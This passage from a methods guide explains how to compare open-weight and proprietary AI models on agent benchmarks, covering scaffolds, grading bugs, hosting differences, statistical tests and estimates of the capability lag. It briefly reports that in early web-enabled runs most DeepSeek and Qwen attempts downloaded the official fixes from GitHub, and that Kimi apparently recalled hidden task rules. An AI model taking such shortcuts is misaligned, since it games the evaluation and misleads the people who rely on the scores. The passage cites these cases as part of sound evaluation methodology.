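Open-weight models often run in scaffolds that a proprietary developer built for its own models, which can lower their scores. On Terminal-Bench's launch chart for version 3.0, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex and Fable 5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, but the open-weight GLM 5.2 also ran in Claude Code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 chains of coding tasks. The share of chains that GLM-5.3-Flash solved was 29 percentage points lower in Codex CLI than in mini-SWE-agent. The model also broke existing tests far more often in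 Codex CLI and the other two scaffolds than in mini-SWE-agent.

Proprietary models seem to gain less from running in their own developer's scaffold. *Harness or Model?* (2026) ran 80 private tasks in the developer's scaffold and in a neutral one. Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's scaffold (interval −10.0 to +7.5), and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's (interval −4.4 to +6.9). Liu and Han found that Opus 5.5 did about 2 points better in Claude Code than in the alternatives, but the difference wasn't significant after correction. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the advantage is 5.2 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.7 for Fable 5, each with a margin of about 3 points from variation between runs alone.

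A neutral scaffold is the simplest choice for comparing models. A buyer who will use each model in its best scaffold should test that instead, but must try the same number of scaffolds for each model and choose between them on separate validation tasks. Running both models in two or more scaffolds shows whether the ranking depends on the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends this, and found that agreement between scaffolds on model rankings varied from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing research results.

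The models should also have the same network access. Liu and Han ran everything offline because, in early runs with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the official fix from GitHub.

### A common set-up and its grading faults

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* attempted to hold as many of these conditions constant as possible. Its software accepts any scaffold that provides one Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. It runs the attempts on hundreds of virtual machines, connects to every model through the same library, and records each model call and its cost. An evaluator can therefore replace the model without changing anything else.

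The project tested seven proprietary models and two open-weight ones, DeepSeek V3 and R1, on nine benchmarks. Earlier evaluations had tested at least four of these models in the same scaffold on only two of those benchmarks.

A shared set-up still depends on its grading software. On the 41 τ-bench airline tasks that involve the database, the project's general-purpose scaffold, Generalist, trailed Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for τ-bench, by 13 points over nine models. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced the gap to ungraded conversations.

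τ-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends, either because the agent hands the customer to a human or because the simulated customer sends a stop signal. Generalist usually sends a closing message and exits. If the simulated customer doesn't reply with the signal, the grader never runs, and the software records a failure. The grader had run on 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of Generalist's.

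Liu graded the missing conversations from the saved records. Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes as long as it leaves the database unchanged. Passing those tasks doesn't show much skill, but Tool-Calling had already been getting credit for such passes. On tasks that require changing the database, Generalist's success rate still rose from 28% to 33%.

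The fault also distorted comparisons between models. Liu's results for one proprietary and one open-weight model show how much:

| Set-up | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, as published | 52% | 17% | 35 points |
| Generalist, everything graded | 60% | 37% | 23 points |
| Tool-Calling, everything graded | 49% | 38% | 11 points |

DeepSeek V3 attempted each of the 41 tasks in Generalist only once, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Chance can't explain the difference between the first two rows, because they are based on the same conversations.

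Liu found three other kinds of fault:

- The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* counted some model calls twice, which exactly doubled the recorded usage in 70 of 134 runs and left 46 unaffected. One run of Opus 4.1 appears at $149.98 but cost $74.99. The costs from this project in earlier sections may be too high for the same reason.
- In 68% of the airline records, the agent's list of actions also contains the grader's own actions, which would mislead anyone who analyses the records or trains on them.
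- Grading saved τ²-bench conversations again with newer software changed the scores. One announced correction moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. An unfixed bug lowered four scores by 59 to 82 points without an error message.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* maintainers confirmed its three faults within five weeks and added warnings, but left the published numbers in place. Liu mainly recommends reporting the share of attempts that the grader scored. In the Generalist case, reporting "30%, with 51% graded" would have alerted readers to the problem. An evaluator should also grade both models with the same version of the software and regrade old results before comparing them with new ones.

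Manual checks can matter as much. Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard page lists Opus 4.5 in Claude Code at 77.8% on CORE-Bench Hard with automatic grading and 95.5% after manual grading. If people check one model's failures by hand, they need to check the other's too.

### Access to the model

An evaluator can run an open-weight model on their own computers or pay a hosting company for access, but can use a proprietary model only through services that its owner controls or authorises. The request format can also affect scores. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax measured a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the common one that OpenAI introduced. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3 points on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface.

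#### Reasoning effort, limits and refusals

Most current models have a setting for how much they reason before acting. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) compared low and high settings for models that control robots. The high setting added 17.2 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 14.6 for Opus 5.5, but only 2.3 for Gemini 4 Argon, which was already succeeding on most tasks. The gap between two models could therefore depend on the setting used to compare them.

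The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found no improvement from more reasoning in 21 of 36 comparisons. This is weak evidence that more reasoning doesn't help agents, because about half the comparisons would show no improvement by chance if the amount of reasoning made no difference. The evidence is also limited to models from 2025.

The same label can mean different settings for different models. In that project, "high" gave Anthropic's models up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, while OpenAI doesn't disclose what its labels mean. Epoch AI adds that some scaffolds adjust the effort in ways an evaluator can't see or correct. It is probably fairest to run each model at its highest setting, or at settings that cost about the same per task, and to report the tokens used.

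Limits on the number of steps can also favour one model. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), a study of agents that write rules for detecting cyberattacks, open-weight models matched the strongest proprietary ones when they had enough turns. The benchmark's published limit is 70 messages, and an attempt that reaches it loses credit even for the parts it completed. A comparison at that limit partly measures which models finish in fewer messages. A buyer may care about that, but an evaluator should report how many of each model's attempts reached the limit.

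Evaluators should also count refusals separately. A proprietary service may block a security task that the same evaluator could run on open weights without a filter. Models refused two of the 74 tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0, which lowered scores by 2.7 percentage points. A refusal is a failure in a measure of what a customer can get done, but an evaluator who wants to measure what the model can do should also report the score without the refused tasks.

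#### Models that change without notice

An open-weight model's weights stay the same as long as someone keeps the file, but the owner of a proprietary model offered as a service can change its weights, safety rules or serving software without changing its name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists lower accuracy, new refusals and badly formatted output among the possible effects of such changes.

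*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. The effect it measured was strong in May and absent in all eight runs in June, although the version name and the procedure hadn't changed. The researchers attribute this to an unannounced update, which is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT models on the same materials-science questions for 18 months, and their error shifted sharply within a day when OpenAI changed the service in November 2024.

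The practical precaution is to run both models in the same period and record the dates and exact version names. Repeating part of the benchmark at the end reveals only large changes in success rate. With 100 repeated tasks and a run-to-run variance of 0.16 per task, the difference between two runs has a standard error of 5.7 points, so the check would reliably detect only a shift of about 16 points or more.

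#### Hosts of the same open weights

Hosting providers can reduce a model's accuracy by storing its numbers less precisely, or through bugs and wrong settings. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 hosted versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. The versions' average scores over a set of benchmarks ranged from 73.8 to 78.6, and their scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%.

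AIME has only 30 problems, so some of that range may be due to chance. Group averages are more convincing. The six versions that used 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones scored an average of 9.0 points lower on AIME and 5.5 points lower on MATH-500, which has 500 problems.

The software that runs the model can have a similar effect. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a small DeepSeek model's scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, differed by up to 16.6 points depending on the inference software.

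Epoch AI traced low scores to hosts that rejected requests because of rate limits, cut answers short, or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many hosts, didn't send Amazon's service the correct reasoning setting for gpt-oss, so the model scored the same at all three reasoning levels. Hosts were noticeably worse at running new models than established ones. That puts open-weight models at a disadvantage just after release, when people are most likely to compare them with proprietary ones.

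Most of these measurements come from question benchmarks, but OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench: Airline* page (2026) reports results for agents, with the same tasks, simulated customer, step limit and grading for every host. For most models with a reported figure, the standard deviation between runs is about 1 to 4 points, so a difference of two or three points between hosts after a single run could easily be chance.

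Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, found that many of the odd scores users reported came from wrong sampling settings. It then found widespread differences between other hosts and its own service. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces tests that compare a host's results with Moonshot's. A full check takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. An evaluator without that equipment can use the developer's own service as a reference, unless the tasks are too confidential to send there.

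### Where to get the proprietary score

An evaluator who has tested an open-weight model needs a proprietary score to compare it with, and there are three places to get one.

The developer's own figure is free to use and usually reflects expert settings and reliable hardware. Such figures seem trustworthy for simple benchmarks. Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA, a set of science questions, with its own runs and found that most agreed closely. But agent scores, unlike scores on question benchmarks, also depend on a scaffold, container and step limit, which the developer chooses and may have tried in several versions. The developer's figure therefore shows what the model can achieve in favourable conditions, and it should not be compared directly with the score of an open-weight model in a default scaffold.

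A leaderboard uses the same tasks for every model and may publish the result of each task, which allows a paired comparison. Its entries can still differ in scaffold, date and grading version. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* avoids some of these problems, but it is now more useful as a design to copy than as a source of current scores. Princeton University has stopped adding new models, the project archived its code in July 2026, and Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page notes faults in 24 of the 50 tasks.

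Rerunning both models under the same conditions is the best basis for claiming that one is better than the other, and it gives results for each task. Its main weakness is that the evaluator may set up either model badly and mistake the resulting low score for a lack of ability. The evaluator can check for this by comparing the new results with the developer's figure and the leaderboard.

Suppose an evaluator runs Fable 5 once on Terminal-Bench 2.1, in Claude Code. The leaderboard's 83.1% comes from five runs and has a margin of 2.0 points, which implies a standard error of about 1.0 point for the average and 2.3 for a single run. The difference between the new run and the published score has a margin of about 5 points. If the new score is 75%, chance probably doesn't explain the gap, and the evaluator should look for crashed containers, ungraded attempts or a wrong reasoning setting before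 comparing Fable 5 with other models. The evaluator should also check the open-weight model's score against its developer's figure in the same way.

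## Judge a published gap between an open-weight and a proprietary model

Most people who read an evaluation can't rerun it. They have a launch chart, paper or leaderboard that gives one percentage each for an open-weight model and a proprietary one, and a claim that the first beats, matches or trails the second. To check that claim, they need the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each, the source of the proprietary score and, if possible, the result of each task.

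The source of the proprietary score can matter more than the sampling error. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published with new models in one week of September 2026. Each table mixes the company's own runs with figures from rivals' announcements and public leaderboards, although it looks like a single experiment. Claude Opus 5 has 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0 in Anthropic's table and in Google's, which copied the figure, but 68.3% in Meta's. Snorkel AI's listing has 44.3%, so these sources may count success differently. On AutomationBench, a test of office software workflows, Opus 5 has 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's.

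Marie doesn't object to quoting a published score if the conditions are the same. But papers often compare a fresh, well-tuned run of a new model with older or third-party scores for its rivals.

### When only the totals are published

Suppose a paper reports that an open-weight agent solved 74 of 165 tasks and a proprietary agent solved 65, with one attempt each. The lead is 5.5 points, and the unpaired 95% interval runs from about −5 to +16. A paired test depends on which tasks each agent solved, and these totals are compatible with very different answers:

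| Overlap between the agents | Only the open-weight agent solves | Only the proprietary agent solves | Standard error of the lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The open-weight agent solves everything the other solves | 9 | 0 | 1.8 points | 0.002 |
| Typical, by Wang's rule | about 25 | about 16 | 3.8 | 0.16 |
| Results unrelated | about 45 | about 36 | 5.4 | 0.32 |
| No solved task in common | 74 | 65 | 7.1 | 0.45 |

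With these totals, the mid-p version of McNemar's test gives a significant result only if the proprietary agent solved at most five tasks that the open-weight agent failed. Checking this requires the task-level results.

If the developers don't publish them, the typical row is the best guess. Wang recommends the rule for judging the likely significance of results that other people have reported. Here it gives an interval of about −2 to +13 points, so the paper probably hasn't shown which agent is better. Wang also looks at Meta's report on its open-weight Llama 3 models, which gives unpaired intervals of about 7 points on either side of a score. By that method, a gap has to reach about 10 points (7 × √2) to be significant, and many of the gaps in Meta's table are smaller.

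Some claims can be judged without task-level results. With one run per task, a lead must be at least six tasks to be significant under the exact McNemar test, so the five-task gap between the two Opus models on OSWorld 2.0 can't be significant. In the example with 165 tasks, a lead of 18 or more would be significant even if the agents' results were unrelated.

This function returns the lead and the first three standard errors in the table:

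```python
from math import sqrt
def from_totals(a, b, n):
    p, q = a/n, b/n
    gap, mean = p - q, (p + q)/2
    best = sqrt((abs(gap) - gap**2)/n)          # winner solves all the loser solves
    typical = sqrt(mean*(1 - mean)/n)           # Wang's rule
    unpaired = sqrt((p*(1 - p) + q*(1 - q))/n)  # results unrelated
    return gap, best, typical, unpaired
from_totals(74, 65, 165)   # 0.055, 0.018, 0.038, 0.054
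```

If variation between runs accounts for 70% of the variance of a gap, as it probably did on Terminal-Bench 2.0, making three attempts per task reduces the typical standard error to $\sqrt{0.3 + 0.7/3}$, or 0.73, of its single-attempt value.

### "No significant difference" does not mean "matches"

The smaller the benchmark, the more likely it is to miss a real difference between an open-weight model and a proprietary one. On 50 tasks with one attempt each, an open-weight model that is really 10 points worse would show no significant difference about 70% of the time. Its developer may then announce that it matches the proprietary model.

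As Bowyer and colleagues point out, a test for a difference at the 5% level is the same as checking whether the 95% interval excludes zero. A claim that two models match needs a different check: whether the interval excludes every gap large enough to matter. The evaluator first chooses a margin $\Delta$, say 5 points, below which a gap makes no practical difference. Then come two one-sided tests, one of whether the open-weight model is worse by $\Delta$ or more, and one of whether it is better by $\Delta$ or more. If $\hat d$ is the observed gap and $s$ its standard error, the models count as equivalent if

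$$\frac{\hat d + \Delta}{s} > 1.645 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\Delta - \hat d}{s} > 1.645,$$

which is the same as

$$|\hat d| < \Delta - 1.645\,s.$$

The value 1.645 cuts off 5% of a normal distribution on one side. The test requires the whole 90% interval to lie between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. Drug regulators use the same kind of test to decide whether a generic medicine is equivalent to the original.

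This test is hard to pass on a small benchmark. With 300 tasks and scores near 50%, Wang's rule gives a standard error of 2.9 points. For a margin of 5 points, the observed gap must be under $5 - 1.645 \times 2.9$, or about 0.3 points. One task is worth 0.33 points, so the two agents must solve exactly the same number of tasks in their single runs. Two equally good agents would do that only about one time in twenty. They would need about 860 tasks to have an 80% chance of passing, slightly more than the 785 needed to detect a true 5-point gap.

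A buyer who wants to switch to a cheaper open-weight model may only need to know that it isn't much worse than the proprietary one. The first of the two tests is then enough, and a large lead for the open-weight model no longer counts against the claim. With one test or both, the evaluator has to set the margin before seeing the results, because almost any two models would count as matching if the margin were 15 points.

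### Claims that an open-weight model beats, matches or trails

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of all the models it measured on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%, but scored only 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where GPT-6 Astra led with 63%. According to its methodology page, the company runs all models under the same conditions and makes three attempts at each task on both benchmarks.

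On Terminal-Bench 4.0's 66 tasks, the typical standard error of a gap is 5.8 points for single runs and about 4.2 for three attempts. With three attempts, a lead therefore has to reach about 8 points to be distinguishable from sampling error, so Kimi can be distinguished only from models that scored below about 59%. Claude Opus 5.5 has 64.8% on the leaderboard that Snorkel AI hosts. If it scored about the same in Artificial Analysis's set-up, Kimi's lead would be 2 points, with an interval of −6 to +10. Even for a claim about these 66 tasks alone, the margin of error would be about 5 points. Moonshot's own launch figures had Opus 5.5 ahead by 0.7 points, and there is also evidence that Kimi recalled hidden rules from some of these tasks. Kimi had the top score, but these results don't establish that it is better than its closest rivals.

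The 29-point deficit on Terminal-Bench-Science is much too large to attribute to chance. Even if you ignore the pairing and the second and third attempts, the standard error is 8.1 points and the 95% interval runs from 13 to 45. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because it was one of the largest among nine benchmarks, but multiplying the p-value by nine to correct for the number of comparisons still leaves it at about 0.003.

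One claim of equality comes from CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which describes DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, as similar in capability to OpenAI's small proprietary model GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI tested V4 Pro and the proprietary models with the same scaffold and token budget. On SWE-bench Verified, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.4 mini 73%. Assuming one attempt at each of the 500 tasks, Wang's rule gives a standard error of 2.0 points and a 90% interval of about −2 to +4 for the gap. That interval lies within a 5-point margin, so the claim passes the equivalence test on this benchmark, unless the unrounded gap is almost 2 points. It wouldn't pass with a 3-point margin, or with the unpaired standard error of 2.8 points.

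DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 79% on the same tasks in CAISI's test. The unpaired interval for V4 Pro's deficit just includes zero (−10.2 to +0.2), so a careless reader could conclude that the two models match. Wang's rule gives an interval of −8.7 to −1.3, which excludes zero.

| Claim | Tasks and attempts | Who ran the proprietary model | Gap (open minus proprietary) | 95% interval | Verdict |
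|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 × 3 | Artificial Analysis; score here from the public leaderboard | +2 | −6 to +10 | Not established |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro matches GPT-5.4 mini on SWE-bench Verified | 500 × 1 (assumed) | CAISI | +1 | −3 to +5 | Probably right, within 5 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified | 500 × 1 (assumed) | CAISI | −5 | −9 to −1 | Probably wrong |
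| Kimi K3.1 Pro trails GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 × 3 | Artificial Analysis | −29 | −45 to −13 | Right |

Allowing for correlation within repositories would widen the SWE-bench Verified intervals, and the two verdicts there are close enough to change.

### Several benchmarks at once

Small benchmarks can be convincing together when none of them is alone. If benchmark $i$ has an observed gap $\hat d_i$ with standard error $s_i$, the most precise average gives each one a weight of $1/s_i^2$:

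$$\hat d = \frac{\sum_i \hat d_i/s_i^2}{\sum_i 1/s_i^2}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i 1/s_i^2}}.$$

Suppose an open-weight model leads by 4 points on each of eight benchmarks with 100 tasks, and every lead has a standard error of 5 points. No single lead is close to significant. The average lead has a standard error of $5/\sqrt{8}$, or 1.8 points, and a 95% interval of 0.5 to 7.5 points, so the model is probably better on this collection of tasks. Counting wins discards most of this information. A model that wins six of eight benchmarks has p = 0.29 in a coin-toss test.

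The benchmarks also have to contain different tasks. All the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 come from version 3.0, so a lead on both versions is little more evidence than a lead on one.

#### Gaps differ from benchmark to benchmark

The weighted average treats every benchmark as a measurement of the same gap, which is rarely true. CAISI's nine benchmarks give these gaps between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6:

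| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | −17 |
| PortBench (rewriting tools in another programming language) | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | −14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| PUMaC 2024 (maths contest) | 96% | 95% | +1 |
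| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| SMT 2025 (maths contest) | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (maths contest) | 97% | 92% | +5 |

The average gap is −4.8 points. To generalise to other benchmarks of this kind, an evaluator should treat each benchmark as one observation, just as a repository counts as one cluster. The nine gaps have a standard deviation of 8.6 points, which gives a standard error of 2.9 and, with Student's t-distribution, an interval of about −11 to +2. More tasks per benchmark would hardly narrow the interval. The average also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Three of the nine are maths contests, and if each of CAISI's five subject areas counts equally, the average gap is −7.7 points.

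According to CAISI, DeepSeek's technical report didn't include the first three benchmarks in the table. V4 Pro trails by an average of 16 points on those three and leads by an average of 0.7 points on the other six. That doesn't prove that DeepSeek picked its benchmarks for their results, because PortBench isn't public and scores on several of the six are so close to 100% that there is little room for a gap. CAISI's own chart of the missing benchmarks shows only those on which V4 Pro lags. The full suite is a fairer basis for comparison because CAISI committed to it in advance.

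Choosing which benchmarks to publish can make one of two equally good models appear to lead. Suppose a developer runs both models on twelve benchmarks, and each gap has a standard error of 5 points. If the developer publishes only the four results that most favor its own model, the average lead will be about 5.1 points. A reader who doesn't know about the other eight will calculate a 95% margin of error of 4.9 points and conclude that the lead is significant. If the models also have real strengths and weaknesses, as V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 do, choosing benchmarks can shift the average much further. The developer can prevent this by fixing the list of benchmarks before the evaluation or by publishing all twelve results.

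#### When an index changes its benchmarks

The gap also depends on choices made by independent testers. In late October 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. Three days later, Artificial Analysis released version 5 of the index, on which Astra scores 57 and Kimi 46. The gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader, Opus 5.5, grew from 3 points to 12.

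Sampling error can't explain such a jump. A rough calculation with Wang's rule gives the 12-point gap a margin of 2 or 3 points. It comes almost entirely from four benchmarks that Artificial Analysis added or replaced, which carry half of the weight:

| Benchmark | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
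| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | at most 28% | at least 2.7 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics research problems) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

On the other half of the index, the two models score nearly the same. Artificial Analysis emphasises that 60% of the new index uses private tests or hidden answers, but more than half of the gap comes from Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, which aren't private. Harder tasks probably explain much of the change. Neither version of the index is wrong, but a claim about the gap should include the version number.

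### How large the gap is in late 2026

Because points mean different things on different indexes, analysts often convert the gap into months. They usually find the date when a proprietary model first reached the open-weight model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with another Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, which makes models from different years comparable. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with 337. Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months.

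The same method gave a lag of 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, and neither model changed between the two measurements. A lag measured back from today grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model.

The best proprietary score also rises in steps, so a small error in a model's score can change the lag by months. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo scored 323, only 14 points below Kimi, but its match is Fable 5, which came out 84 days before Kimi's match, Fable 5.1. If Kimi's true score were a few points lower, its lag could grow by up to 84 days. Raschka gives no margins of error for the scores or the lag.

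#### Converting with a trend

Another method divides the gap by the speed of progress. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks an agent can complete with a 50% success rate. This length was 1.74 times as long for proprietary models as for open-weight models, and had been doubling for proprietary models every 5.5 months. A factor of 1.74 is $\log_2 1.74 = 0.80$ doublings, so proprietary models were at the open-weight level 0.80 × 5.5 = 4.4 months earlier.

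Open-weight models were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. At that rate they would reach the current proprietary level in 3.1 months. The gap can also be correctly measured as the time since proprietary models reached the current open-weight level, which gives a different figure.

#### What counts as catching up

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged proprietary ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026, based on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date when the leading proprietary model was not significantly better. To decide this, it resamples the benchmark scores and recalculates the index each time. It counts the open-weight model as having "plausibly caught up" if that model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples.

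This rule counts "not significantly different" as a match, so noisier data would make the lag look shorter. Epoch AI also reports an average lag of six months when the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher than the proprietary model's. That figure is the better one to compare with Raschka's, which also makes no allowance for noise in the scores.

The average gap was 8 index points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. So the same data can support a gap of four, six or eight months.

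Index points don't convert into the same number of percentage points on every benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model that improves from 145 to 150 on the index should gain 10 percentage points on WeirdML (machine-learning tasks) but 24 on ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles), although the two benchmarks are equally difficult on average.

#### Why the estimates disagree

CAISI gave the longest estimate, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026, level with GPT-5. It estimates one ability for each model and one difficulty for each task, on a scale where 200 more points of ability triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 ± 28, so chance can't explain the difference. But CAISI gives no interval for the eight-month estimate.

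*How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks scores on the Intelligence Index, puts the same model only 2.2 months behind, level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. That is the smallest lag the page has recorded, and the largest is 9.8 months.

| Source | Open-weight model and date | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek V4 Pro, at release | Intelligence Index | 2.2 |
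| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Progress Index | 3 |
| Mozilla | Trend to September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | Best model each day, January to May 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4 or 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's own suite | 8 |

The 2.2-month and 8-month figures describe the same model, so the choice of tasks must account for much of the disagreement. Whether the tasks are private seems to be important. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones. Epoch AI also says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune more aggressively on public ones, and that its own estimate may therefore be too low.

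For general use, the best open-weight model in late 2026 is probably three to six months behind the best proprietary models, and plausibly eight months behind on work unlike the public benchmarks. Only Raschka's figure includes Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the older estimates may be somewhat too long. All these estimates count only models that the public can use, so companies with stronger unreleased models are further ahead.

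#### Cybersecurity

The lag seems to be longer on hacking tasks than in general. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, on which GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in a joint British and American government test in July 2026, while leading US models averaged 76.2%.

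The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro has done better. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of both models on three simulated computer networks. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026 and Kimi's weights from November, a lag of about five months, which fits the institute's July estimate of four to seven months. Neither model completed the hardest network. Comparable results on only three networks can't establish that the two models are equally good at hacking in general.

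## Report the result without claiming too much

An outsider comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini has to assume how many attempts each model made per task and guess how many tasks both models solved. The people who ran the evaluation know these figures and could easily publish them, but most reports leave out such details.

### How common good reporting is

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. The papers came from the proceedings of six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 17% drew any of their tasks at random from a defined set, although the usual confidence interval assumes random sampling. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without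 peer review, and it predates most current agent benchmarks.

*FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark of agents that curate knowledge about fruit-fly genes, lists five influential agent benchmarks that were published without formal intervals or significance tests: SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld.

Recent practice varies. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gives no intervals for its main results, on the grounds that each agent made only one long run per task. A single run is no reason to omit an interval, because the usual formula needs only one result per task. The paper does include a warning against reading the results as a leaderboard, and it reports the variation over four runs on six of its benchmarks. *FlyAOC* also relies on fixed runs, but it gives intervals from resampling the genes and notes that they don't describe repeated runs. The margins on Terminal-Bench's leaderboard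 cover only the variation between runs and leave out the error from sampling tasks.

Other details are missing even more often. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited about 100,000 public results from 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the measurement, such as the temperature. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold about half the time. The audit relies on shared databases, so it may count a setting as missing when the developer published it elsewhere.

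Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, inspected 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents. None of them showed, next to the headline score, how many attempts had failed to run, crashed or been skipped.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after trying to explain a gap of about ten points between two SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model. The two reports had used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had changed in the meantime. None of the eight agent papers they audited disclosed what the runs had cost or identified the exact software environment. One person did all the scoring, so another auditor might disagree about borderline cases.

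### What to report

Miller proposes reporting each score with the number of tasks, the number of clusters if there are any, and the standard error in parentheses. Each comparison would include the paired difference, its standard error and 95% interval, and the correlation between the two models' results.

To see what the second format adds, suppose a model called Dreadnought beats one called Galleon by about 3 points on each of two benchmarks and loses by 2.5 points on a third. The intervals for both wins include zero. The only difference that chance can't easily explain is Galleon's lead on the third benchmark, which has 5,000 questions.

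Bjarnason and colleagues recommend estimating pass@1 from several runs, choosing the number of runs with a power analysis, and also reporting pass@k and pass^k. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka adopted these recommendations in their study of coding agents. Miller also recommends a power analysis, and repeated attempts where they would noticeably reduce the error.

An interval also needs a label identifying the claim it supports. In AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the success rate on the benchmark's own questions "benchmark accuracy" and the rate on similar questions "generalized accuracy" (introduced in NIST's *New Report*, 2026).

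The proposals above don't cover how the evaluator set up and selected the agents. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends documenting every round of adjustments to an evaluation and its effect on the results. The table combines these proposals with the sources of error from earlier sections.

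| What to report | Misreading it prevents | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
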